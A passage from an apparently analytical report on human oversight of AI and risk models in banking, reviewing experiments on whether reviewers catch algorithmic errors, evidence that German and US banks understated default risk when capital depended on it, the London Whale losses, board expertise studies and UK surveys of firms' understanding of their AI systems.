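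A supplier has dealings with its customers that aren't recorded in any database, while a car-loan underwriter probably has much the same information as the machine. If that explains the difference, sending borderline cases to a loan officer helps only where the officer can learn something the machine doesn't have, for instance by calling the applicant's employer.

Managers can also encourage loan officers to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This made officers' decisions more accurate and fairer in a field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), *The Power of Disagreement*, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Dreyfuss and Hoong's findings seem to support the opposite advice, but the specialists they studied had no grounds for disagreeing with the model, while working loan officers sometimes do.

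Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank that sent customers investment advice, either directly from an AI or with a banker having the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow it when a banker was involved, especially on riskier choices, and they ended up better off. Their beliefs about the quality of the advice did not explain the difference. If the AI were faulty, however, the banker's involvement would make customers more willing to follow bad advice, unless the banker caught the fault.

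### Explanations and inherited tools

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published a more direct test of whether people catch errors. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five decisions on credit applications by a simple decision tree. Two were right and three were wrong. In one of the wrong decisions, the algorithm refused someone because its data wrongly included a debt collection account. In another, it looked only at debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the last, it refused an applicant without considering their £280,000 income. Participants earned money for each right answer.

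They saw one of four explanations, chosen at random. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants. The second listed only the inputs the algorithm had used, and how much each one mattered. A third combined elements of both, and the last added the exact rule the algorithm had followed. The percentages of participants who judged each decision correctly were roughly:

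| Decision | All data | Inputs used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96 | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| Correct refusal | 94 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Refusal from false data | 92 | 94 | 94 | 92 |
| Refusal on one input alone | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Refusal that ignored income | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| All five | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |

People are good at spotting an error they can check against a document. Over nine in ten participants noticed the contradiction when the applicant's profile showed no debt collection account. They were much worse at spotting poor reasoning from correct data, and showing them the rule made them worse still. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether it made sense. They also suggest that extra information may make the error harder to notice. Participants given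 the fuller explanations were worse at challenging a decision but more confident that they could (76% to 78%, against 72%).

The comparison is imperfect because only the first explanation listed the inputs that the tree had left out, which may have prompted people to wonder why income had not counted. But the result still casts some doubt on the idea that explanations restore control, because the rule exactly described a model simple enough to print.

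For the first explanation, the formula above gives a catch rate of about 73% and a spoiling rate of about 5%. At those rates, a human check reduces errors only if the algorithm is wrong more than about 6% of the time. For people who saw the rule, the threshold is nearly 8%. These thresholds assume that the three kinds of error are equally common and that a wrong approval costs as much as a wrong refusal, both of which are unlikely in a real bank. The figures probably also overstate how well reviewers would do at work. Three of the five decisions were wrong and the participants knew to expect errors, whereas a reviewer who had approved 200 good decisions that morning would be less alert.

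Belton and colleagues report an earlier result similar to the FCA's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that transparent models do not always help and that the amount of information alone can make mistakes harder to detect.

Professionals did better in a field experiment. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made the best decisions when they had a lot of information and the machine's explanations. The combination made them rethink their decisions, reduced gender bias and drew their attention to patterns they had overlooked. The FCA's participants were consumers judging whether an algorithm had erred, while the evaluators were staff predicting who would repay, so either the people or the task could explain the difference. I would not attribute it to expertise alone, because an explanation may help someone use a good model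 without helping them recognise a bad one.

Auditors are also less likely to follow up on a suspicious result when somebody else built the test. *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, an AlphaGalileo press release, describes an experiment in which Li, Gold and colleagues gave 173 auditors a scenario where a data test showed one suspicious patch in a company's sales figures. Among those told that they had developed the test themselves, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. That share was 26% among those told that they had inherited the test, and 34% when the inherited test came with a memo on how it was developed.

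If the three groups were of equal size, the memo changed the minds of about five people, so its effect is much less certain than the gap between builders and inheritors. That gap matters for any bank that uses third-party models, because nearly everyone who works with such a model has inherited it, with the vendor's documentation in place of the memo.

Auditors can be too suspicious as well. In experiments reported by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors always received the same conclusion from a specialist, and only the specialist's reliance on AI varied. Auditors who had just reflected on their weakest skills discounted the AI-reliant advice. Those who had reflected on their strongest skills did not, and in a second experiment they gave it more weight than a neutral group did. Because the advice was always sound, the experiments did not test whether the more confident auditors would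 also have accepted bad advice.

### Language models, pressure and a second AI

Reviewers have done fairly well where they can check an AI's work immediately. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings courts make when a defendant, often someone sued over a debt, does not respond. People reviewed each requirement for such a ruling with an AI assistant's recommendations, and generally did better than either unassisted people or the assistant alone. They caught most of its mistakes. Over-reliance appeared across the requirements, but it affected few cases for each one, and the gains from good advice outweighed it. A loan officer has a harder job, because nothing in the file shows whether the borrower will repay.

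People find it harder to reject a wrong answer when AI systems agree on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. When they started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them only 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. The teams were more often too cautious, missing 3.9% of their opportunities to take good advice. They missed 64.5% of these opportunities when one AI confirmed their own wrong answer.

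Question-answering contests are very different from banking, but the finding matters if firms use AI to help monitor their agents, as the FSB suggests. An agent and a monitor built on the same foundation model could well make the same mistake.

People also give way to pressure from customers. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), about 1,200 participants, most of them with high financial literacy, played the part of investment advisers. Before any pressure, they endorsed 13.3% of the high-risk fraudulent investments, while the AI models endorsed almost none. Under sustained pressure from a keen investor, people suppressed their warnings in 16% to 26% of the high-risk cases, while the AI models almost never did. The participants were not checking an AI's output, so the experiment does not measure oversight, but it does suggest that adding a human to a fraud-warning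 system could remove some correct warnings, particularly if the human is talking to a customer.

Evidence on bank staff using language-model assistants is only starting to appear. *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* (Castro, 2026) is a registered trial at a commercial bank with a customised credit-assessment tool. Half the branches get a colleague who helps the others use it, and the researchers will measure the quality of loan officers' assessments. A related trial, *Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations*, began in September 2026 and runs to the end of 2027, but its main outcome is how officers deal with their colleagues and supervisors. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, also registered, randomly chosen loan officers get an assistant trained on the bank's past lending. These trials should show whether the tools improve lending, but they won't show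 how many of the tools' errors officers catch unless the researchers plant errors or identify them afterwards.

### Complexity, workload and experience

None of these experiments with finance staff varied a model's complexity while holding its accuracy constant, so they did not test the central prediction of the complexity argument. The FCA used a decision tree, the Joint Research Centre a random forest (many decision trees combined by voting) and Costello and colleagues a neural network, but comparing these studies doesn't help much because the people, tasks and stakes also differed. The evidence on explanations is better but mixed. It counts against the idea that a faithful explanation will reliably narrow the gap, but leaves open whether people would do even worse with an elaborate model and no explanation.

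The experiments also provide little evidence about fatigue, because participants judged only five cases in the FCA's experiment and 12 pairs in the Joint Research Centre's. The insurer in the FSB's case studies receives 4,000 requests a month.

Workload also determines which cases a reviewer sees. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), 167 security analysts sorted a queue of 25 emails, some with an AI agent's verdicts and some without. In the commercial product, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless and analysts review only the rest, which saves a great deal of time. In the experiment's queue, the agent flagged eight of every ten malicious emails (a recall of 0.8). Under the product's usual arrangement, no analyst would see the other two. Similarly, if a bank refers only borderline applications to its officers, they don't see the ones on which the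 model is confidently wrong.

Experience makes people less willing to follow the AI, which can help or hurt their decisions. Among Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, those with less time in the industry did worse alone but gained more from the AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on tutoring decisions. The lay people accepted more wrong suggestions in most conditions, but there was no significant difference when the AI gave only its written reasoning. This exception is worth testing in finance, where language models produce fluent reasons for everything they recommend. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a team's skill at the questions did not predict its skill at using AI, so a bank cannot assume that its best underwriters will also be best at reviewing an AI's recommendations.

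Almost all of these experiments gave individual cases to one person or a small team. None included directors or examiners, who work from summaries and records. The Joint Research Centre's results also suggest why good reviewers would not be enough. Its researchers found the shift against women by pooling nearly 17,000 choices, and a banker who made 12 of them could not have seen it.

### Accountability without a person in every decision

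Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that Bank of England and FSB executives also doubted the value of a "human in the loop", a person who checks individual decisions. The executives suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important.

If officers make as many decisions worse as they correct, a bank gains nothing by having them approve each one, and it could use the same hours to study the results in bulk. Green (2022), quoted in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), made a stronger argument. Green argued that people cannot perform the oversight that policies ask of them, so these policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms, and institutions should take over as the main check.

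But a senior manager who is accountable for a loan model still needs someone to discover when it has gone wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into real-time checks on single outputs, systemic monitoring of performance over many cases, and compliance checks against rules and contracts. The officials' position makes most sense as a case for moving people from checking single outputs to monitoring performance. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. That is the position of a loan officer who approves 300 AI decisions a day, and of a director who signs a statement of accountability for a model whose faults never reach the board's reports.

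Incentives may be the better argument for accountability. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's interviews sided with their employer, so making a manager personally answerable for a discriminatory model might change what the employer wants. This is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it, because none of them varied who would take the blame.

Systemic monitoring may let a bank reopen wrongly refused applications, but it comes too late to stop an AI agent's irreversible payments, which still need approval or a hard limit beforehand. European lenders have less freedom to choose, since the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and the EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by machines.

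Researchers could test the officials' claim much as they have tested the reviewers. They would give managers monthly reports on several models, one of them with a planted fault, and record how long each manager took to notice the fault and whether they then withdrew the model.

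## What bank records and past failures show

In a bank, someone often benefits when a model's error goes uncorrected, unlike in experiments on AI oversight, where researchers plant the errors and no participant gains if one survives. A loan model that underrates risk lets the bank lend more with the same capital, and a trading model that does so lets traders take bigger positions without breaking their limits. Bank records show how well banks policed their models when mistakes were profitable. Most of these models are older and simpler than today's AI, which limits what the records can prove about neural networks, but the records do show whether people can lose control of a model they can read.

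### Estimates that fell when capital depended on them

Under the first Basel Accord, a bank had to back every unsecured company loan with the same share of capital, however safe the company was. Under the second accord, which took effect in Germany in 2007, banks could keep a fixed requirement of €8 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending. Alternatively, they could estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year and put it into an official formula, so that a lower estimate meant less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model a bank used to make these estimates.

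Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked whether the estimates stayed accurate once capital depended on them. They used data for 2008 to 2012 from the German central bank's register of loans of €1.5 million or more. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 large ones adopted the new approach, and they made about half of the loans. These banks moved their portfolios across in stages, as supervisors approved the models, so for several years the same bank estimated default probabilities for two sets of loans, and only one set of estimates affected its capital.

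Suppose a machine-tool maker borrows from two of these banks. One has moved the loan to the new approach, and the other is still waiting for approval. Both banks are estimating the same thing, because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. Behn and colleagues compared such pairs by fitting:

log(PD) = firm-and-year effect + bank-and-year effect + δ·M + loan characteristics + error

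PD is the bank's estimate of the probability of default, and M is 1 if that estimate set the bank's capital and 0 if it did not. The first term accounts for everything about the company in that year, including the effect of a recession, and the second accounts for a bank's general optimism. The coefficient δ measures the remaining difference between estimates that set capital and those that did not. Estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they set capital. Correcting the estimates would raise the capital requirement for the median loan from 5.19% of the unsecured amount to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

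This comparison shows that the two sets of estimates differ, but not which set was wrong. The defaults settle that. Where the estimates did not affect capital, they matched actual defaults in 2008 and slightly overstated them afterwards. Where they did affect capital, they were too low in all five years. The gap was widest for the borrowers who looked safest, where the official formula is steepest and a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital:

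| Bank's estimate of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, on the estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this calculation, the banks were €34.7 billion short of capital, or 76% of what they held against the unsecured part of these loans. The table probably exaggerates the effect of incentives a little, because any group of loans chosen for its low estimates will include some whose estimates were too low by accident. Comparing two banks that lend to the same company avoids this problem.

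The best evidence that the banks knew about the risk is the interest they charged. Behn and colleagues worked out the rates for a subset of loans by matching the register with company accounts. Borrowers paid an average of 8.8% on loans whose risk estimates were used to set capital requirements, against 7.9% on other loans, and the difference held for loans to the same company in the same year. The banks' pricing therefore reflected a risk that their official estimates left out, but supervisors did not see the interest rates.

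The winner's curse could explain the error even if no bank altered its estimates. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model is too optimistic about that company will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan, so each bank ends up with the customers its own model misjudges. This fits the finding that the error was concentrated in new lending. Estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans granted in the year before it, while estimates for existing customers did not fall when their portfolio moved across. Banks may instead have started by moving across the models that made their loans look safest, but this is less plausible because the models that supervisors had approved were better at telling future defaulters from other borrowers, so they should have been more accurate.

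The same finding could also mean that loan officers deliberately kept doubts about new customers out of the file. Some of the models used judgements about a company's management or competitive position, so loan officers now had a reason to do this. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out the winner's curse, but they think the interest rates suggest that lenders were aware of the risk. They stress that they are not alleging outright fraud.

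### Fifteen banks rating the same loans

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and the authorities collect each bank's estimate of the risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these records to compare each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. The data covered 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates of default risk averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it.

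The low estimates came mainly from banks that were short of capital. When a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across whole portfolios, default estimates differed by about one percentage point between the banks with the least and the most spare capital, enough to change the risk weight of a typical loan by a third.

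The benchmark relies on few estimates. An average of only 2.4 banks reported one for each loan, so the "median" was often the midpoint between two banks. The benchmark also shows which banks gave low estimates compared with the others, not which banks were right. But Plosser and Santos did more than most researchers to test other explanations, including that the weaker banks were less competent.

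A badly run bank might both lose capital and estimate risk poorly. Plosser and Santos answer that incompetence would make estimates inaccurate, but not consistently wrong in one direction. Their argument is good but not quite conclusive, because staff who recheck a figure only when it is inconveniently high will unintentionally produce low estimates on average. Even a bank with capable, honest modellers could end up with biased models if nobody gets credit for finding errors that save it money.

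A bank's estimates also fell relative to other banks' when its own capital ratio fell, which a lasting taste for risk among low-capital banks cannot explain. The link was stronger among lead banks, which arrange the loan and have less choice about holding some of it, so it probably did not arise because low-capital banks joined only loans they were unusually optimistic about. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that the estimates left out things the banks knew.

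### Why nobody caught it

Both studies seem to support the view that incentives matter more than complexity. The formulas were easy enough to understand. Behn and colleagues describe one widely used commercial model that a validator could have read in full. Its modellers fit past defaults to accounting ratios such as equity, debt and sales growth, so it closely resembles the old lending scorecard.

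But banks' incentives to underestimate risk seem to matter more where their estimates are harder to check. The US link between low capital and low estimates was stronger for privately held companies than for listed ones, which usually have a public credit rating that an examiner can compare with the bank's figure. The German records may show the same pattern. Banks there could use a simpler version of the new approach, in which they estimated only the probability of default, or an advanced one, in which they also estimated how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that they would lose. Loans under the advanced version tended to have lower risk weights and higher losses. The difference was not statistically reliable in the strictest comparisons, so it is only suggestive. If it is real, the banks used the extra room that the more complex rules gave them.

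According to Behn and colleagues, many banks had more than 100 risk models, with thousands of parameters in total, and supervisors assessed the models one at a time. This made it hard to show that any one model understated risk. Suppose a model covers 1,000 loans and estimates a default rate of 0.38% when the true rate is 0.5%. The estimate implies nearly four defaults a year, and on average there will be five. If defaults are independent and the supervisor wants a false alarm less than 5% of the time, the supervisor can flag the model only in years with at least eight defaults, which will happen about 13% of the time. Pooling five years of data raises the chance of catching the understatement to a little over a third. Researchers who could see every bank's loans at once found the bias easily, but an examiner with one bank's file had little chance of proving it.

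These results apply fairly directly to AI wherever a bank gains from a particular answer, as with capital models and with lending models whose users earn bonuses on volume. A neural network would give developers more choices (which data, which inputs, which of several equally accurate versions), and each choice is a chance to favor the convenient result. The results apply much less well to fraud detection, where the bank pays for most of the errors and so has a strong reason to find them.

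German loan officers could also override a model's estimate if they thought it unreasonable, but a bank that did so too often risked a demand from the supervisor to revise the model. Behn and colleagues doubted that this constraint, rather than self-interest, had caused the errors, because the banks with more discretion did no better. The rule is still awkward, because a cautious bank may limit overrides even when its staff have good reason to make them.

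### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers pay their debts. Traders in the London branch of the bank's chief investment office held positions so large that the affair became known as the "London Whale". The main public account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). It followed a nine-month inquiry in which staff reviewed nearly 90,000 documents, according to Compliance Week.

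Banks commonly limit traders with a measure called value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely:

P(loss > VaR) = 1 − α

At α = 95%, the loss should be larger than the value at risk on about one trading day in twenty. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, the value at risk is 1.645σ. A desk with a σ of $60 million therefore has a value at risk of about $99 million. If a faulty model halves σ, the figure drops to about $49 million, and the traders can double their positions without appearing to take any more risk than before. Nobody has to raise the limit. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

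In the first quarter of 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office used its credit portfolio for high-risk trading. By 17 April, an internal email notice showed that the traders had exceeded one of their limits for 71 days and were over it by 1,074%, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investment website's summary of the Senate findings. The office had no limits on how concentrated its positions could be, which the Senate staff called inexplicable.

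Meanwhile, managers manipulated the internal risk models and pressed traders to overvalue their positions, Treasury & Risk (2013) reported from the Senate findings. The bank described the trading as hedging, or offsetting other risks. It also withheld important information from the OCC, its main supervisor, sometimes at the chief executive's behest. In May, after the scandal broke, the bank withdrew the flawed value-at-risk model. Four months later it revised the model again, which lowered the whole bank's value at risk by 20%.

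The Senate staff also criticised the OCC for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). When OCC examiners later reviewed the portfolio, they concluded that the trades had added to the bank's risk and were "unsafe and unsound".

Complexity played some part, because the instruments were complicated and a flawed model made them look safer than they were. But an alert that a limit has been exceeded by 1,074% takes no mathematics to understand. The lack of concentration limits looks like carelessness, and leaving a breach open for 71 days was careless at best. Incentives explain the overvalued positions and the manipulated models, which hid the losses. Missing information explains the OCC's failure better than the bank's, and the OCC lacked that information largely because the bank withheld it.

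On this evidence, incentives and carelessness caused most of the damage, and complexity seems to have served mainly as an excuse. When an elaborate model gives a more comfortable answer than a simple limit, a manager who can't judge the model can choose to believe it. An official British review of the 2008 crisis, quoted by Di Francesco and colleagues, similarly complained that mathematical sophistication had ended up "providing false assurance" and that banks had ignored plainer warning signs.

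The model changes are the part of the story most relevant to AI. The bank changed its value-at-risk model rarely enough for Senate staff to trace each change and ask who benefited. If a bank retrains a model every week, its risk figure could fall after any of 52 updates a year, and most of those falls will have good reasons. An investigator would find it much harder to identify a fall that had no good reason.

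### Directors who knew finance

Someone on the board might have asked about that limit. Researchers have tried to find out whether boards with more financial knowledge keep their banks out of trouble. In the best-known study, *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) collected the biographies of nearly 600 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks, 13 of them state-owned. In Germany, a supervisory board appoints and oversees a company's executives.

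They scored each person on 14 yes-or-no questions. Three concerned education, five concerned management experience and six concerned finance, such as whether the person had worked in a bank, had traded or invested professionally, or had done so in the United States. A board's score was the average of its members' scores. Among the directors who represented the owners, 37% at private banks had worked in a bank, compared with 14% at state-owned ones. The shares with experience of US financial markets, where the trouble started, were 21% and under 3%.

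Hau and Thum then added up each bank's published losses and write-downs from the start of 2007 to September 2008. They could do this for 25 of the banks. Their basic regression was:

log(losses ÷ total assets) = a₀ + a₁ × board's finance score + error

Banks whose boards had more financial experience tended to have smaller losses, a statistically significant link. A bank whose board scored one standard deviation higher on financial experience lost about 37% less. Hau and Thum give 46%, but they treat a change in the logarithm as a percentage. Education and management experience had no significant link with losses, so general ability does not seem to have been enough.

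The boards with little financial experience were mostly at state-owned banks, which differed from private banks in other ways, so the boards' effect is hard to isolate. Because a reckless chief executive might arrange to have a weak board, Hau and Thum predicted each board's competence from two things a chief executive cannot choose, state ownership and the share of political appointees, and still found a link with losses. But that method works only if state ownership affects losses solely through the board, which is hard to believe. Before the crisis, private banks earned about €200,000 a year per employee and state-owned banks about €40,000. Hau and Thum suggest that weak profits may have pushed banks towards riskier investments. They attribute the weak profits to weak boards, but the cause could equally be what the state-owned banks were set up to do. With 25 banks, no regression can separate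 these two explanations. Hau and Thum had stronger evidence against another explanation, that state-owned banks could not afford good managers. Executive pay at those banks was only about 9.5% lower, and the difference was not significant.

Germany responded with a law in 2009 that requires bank boards to have the knowledge to oversee management. Fifteen years later, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) repeated the scoring for the 17 banks still in the sample. Scores had risen only slightly, the ranking of the banks had barely changed, and the public banks were still well behind. BaFin, the German supervisor, has rejected very few candidates since 2010.

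Hau and colleagues also list more than a dozen studies from other countries and conclude that board competence is generally associated with better performance, though some results in their table are mixed or unclear. In a sample of 20 Chinese banks, directors' financial experience was associated with higher returns, but their education and management experience were associated with lower returns. A study of 40 Indian banks found no clear link.

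Other studies have found the opposite of the German result. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did considerably worse during it. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found that board expertise at 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009 was associated with more risk and no better performance, and attributed this to overconfidence.

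These findings can be reconciled. A director who understands derivatives can use that knowledge to stop a dangerous trade or to approve it with more confidence, depending on what the owners want. Shareholders who gain from risk in good years may well choose experts who will help them take it. If so, expertise improves control only when the board wants control. The evidence for expertise is stronger where the director's job is narrow and mainly involves noticing problems. Choi found that banks with more financial expertise on their audit committees recognise loan losses sooner and more accurately, according to the Daniels School of Management's *Why Financial Expertise on Audit Committees Matters for Banks* (2026).

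These studies all measured knowledge of finance or management, or a director's education, and none measured knowledge of technology, which boards are now recruiting for. In the UK, 52% of the directors financial firms appointed in the year to June 2025 had technology experience, up from 36% a year earlier, according to CIR Magazine's *Boards turn to tech talent amid AI shift*, a report on an EY survey. The survey did not track what happened to the firms afterwards.

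Boards also lose banking knowledge if technologists replace bankers. Credit Suisse's board in 2015 included a Silicon Valley expert on self-driving cars, and Hau and colleagues quote a Swiss financial journalist who judged the board's banking expertise meagre. Eight years later the bank ran into a liquidity crisis. One board proves very little, but a director who can explain how a neural network trains may not see why a particular loan book is dangerous, and the German results suggest that knowledge of the business was what mattered.

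### Banks with more AI staff

*AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test on AI. Operational losses are losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. Large US banks report each one to the Federal Reserve in confidence, so the records include many that never reached the newspapers. McLemore and Mihov studied 259,408 losses of $20,000 or more at 36 banking groups between 2010 and 2018. They measured each group's investment in AI by the share of its employees whose CVs showed AI skills.

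Banking groups whose share of AI staff was one standard deviation higher had operational losses 24% higher the following year. For the median group, which had assets of $174 billion, the difference was about $12 million a quarter. Groups with more AI staff also had rare, very large losses more often.

Banks might hire AI specialists because they are losing money to fraud. To account for this, McLemore and Mihov looked at which universities each group was already recruiting from in 2010. Groups with ties to universities strong in AI research later found it easier to hire AI staff, for reasons unconnected with their losses. The link between AI and losses held when they used only the differences in AI hiring that came from these ties. The design is clever, but with only 36 groups it provides limited evidence. Banks that recruit from leading research universities may also do different kinds of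 business from other banks, and the method would then attribute the effects of that business to AI.

The types of loss make the link harder to interpret. It came from outside fraud, system failures, and disputes over products and the treatment of clients. This last category made up 70% of all losses by value, mostly because of a few very large cases, and includes fines for mis-selling, which can happen without AI. McLemore and Mihov expected automation errors to show up as errors in processing and executing transactions, but they found no significant link there. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the complexity argument, that models make mistakes nobody notices.

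A more persuasive result is that the link was stronger at groups with weak risk management. Good controls seem to have contained much of the extra risk. This fits the complexity and incentives arguments equally well, because a bank with weak controls may lack the skill to improve them or may not want to. McLemore and Mihov warn against extending their result to other risks, and cite research in which banks that adopted AI had fewer bad loans.

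Incentives do not explain every failure. In 2012, a single glitch in an automated trading algorithm cost the brokerage firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour, as McLemore and Mihov recount. Such an error benefits nobody at the firm, and the losses grew so fast that even well-intentioned staff would have had very little time to stop them.

McLemore and Mihov's records stop in 2018, before banks could give their staff large language models. Their measure also counts the people who build AI, so a bank that rents a foundation model would appear to have almost no AI. Such a bank can now use a great deal of AI while employing hardly anyone who understands it.

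## What firms report and what inspectors find

British firms' own answers suggest that many of them are in that position. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October, is the fourth in a series of surveys by the Bank and the FCA. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. For those, most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract instead. A contract can settle who pays for an error and require the vendor to give notice of changes, but it does not help a validator find the error.

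Third-party AI systems are also becoming more important than in-house ones. They made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, but 53% of those that firms rated highly material, meaning that they could have a large effect on the firm. A third-party system was therefore about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be rated highly material. In 2024 the two were equally likely, at 16% each. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems.

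| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026), share of systems | not available | 17% | 56% |
| Three largest model providers, share of those named | 18% | 44% | 54% |

Some of this growth may not be real, because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, against 57% of payment and market infrastructure firms. A sample split evenly between those two groups would have shown 76% using AI, and a sample with three insurers for every payment firm would have shown about 86%, with no change in what any firm did. Generative AI use rose too steeply for a change in the mix of firms to explain easily, though the two surveys also used different categories.

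The earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), asked 118 firms how well they understood the AI they used. Of the roughly 100 firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they understood it only partially and 34% said they understood it completely. The Bank and the FCA attributed the gap largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than their own. A vendor's secrecy can cause this as easily as a model's complexity, and the survey cannot separate the two, so these figures do not establish that the models are too complex for the people in charge of them.

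Secrecy may not be the whole explanation, because in the 2026 figures nearly a quarter of firms did not rely on deep technical understanding even for systems they had developed themselves. One likely reason is that "developed in-house" now often means a firm's own software built around another company's foundation model. If so, the firm's staff understand their own software but take the model on trust.

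The 34% of firms that claimed complete understanding are harder to explain. They may have used no foundation models, or they may have meant that they knew what their systems were for and how well they performed. That would be a sensible definition of understanding, but a validator would use a different one.

Firms were more confident about who was responsible. In 2024, 84% of those using AI had at least one person accountable for their AI framework, and 72% of those using or planning to use it held executive leadership accountable for individual systems. But 64% also named developers and data scientists, 57% named the business users, and most firms reported at least three accountable people or bodies. If a loan model goes wrong at such a firm, the executive can blame the developers, who can blame the lending division that asked for the model. These figures don't show whether the accountable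 executive could tell a serious validation finding from a routine one.

A quarter of firms called insufficient talent a large constraint on their use of AI, and another 56% called it a medium or small one. Firms were more likely to call talent a large constraint than either safety and robustness or explainability. These answers are probably honest, but a shortage of specialists is also easy to admit because it can seem like the labour market's fault.

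### How much a self-rating is worth

The UK survey is voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the full questionnaire, and most of the detailed results come from them. Firms with no AI policy and nobody who can answer questions about it are less likely to take part.

A high percentage among volunteers reveals surprisingly little about everyone else. If a share r of firms answer, and a share a of those have an AI policy, the share across the whole industry is:

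r·a + (1 − r)·b

where b is the unknown share among the firms that stayed silent. In the 2026 survey, 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Suppose one firm in ten had answered. The true share could then lie anywhere between 9%, if no other firm had a policy, and 99%, if they all did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey itself does nothing to narrow the range. Anyone who narrows it is using what they already believe about the other firms.

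The survey also reports understanding by firm, not by system. Ten respondents held 62% of all the highly material AI systems reported in 2026. If all 105 firms answered the question about rented systems, the 24% that relied on deep understanding were about 25 firms. If those 25 include all ten heavy users, firms that claim deep understanding of the systems they rent hold at least 62% of the highly material systems. If they include none of the ten, the share is at most 38%. The published percentages are consistent with both cases, which would be very different to supervise.

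One person or a small team answers the survey for a bank that may have thousands of staff, and "our understanding" could refer to the data scientists, the board or whoever fills in the form. The answers go to the authorities that supervise the firm. In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA published only anonymous totals, which should have encouraged candour, but they also thanked the surveyed firms' supervisors for their support. A cautious compliance officer would have hesitated to report that the firm did not understand its models.

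Even an honest answer can mislead, because people often misjudge their own understanding, as participants did in the FCA's experiment on credit decisions. The best firms may also underrate themselves. A bank with a strong validation team has a list of what it doesn't know about its models, so it may report partial understanding, while a small lender that has never examined its models reports complete understanding. Ranking firms by their self-ratings could therefore put them in the wrong order.

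### What worries firms around the world

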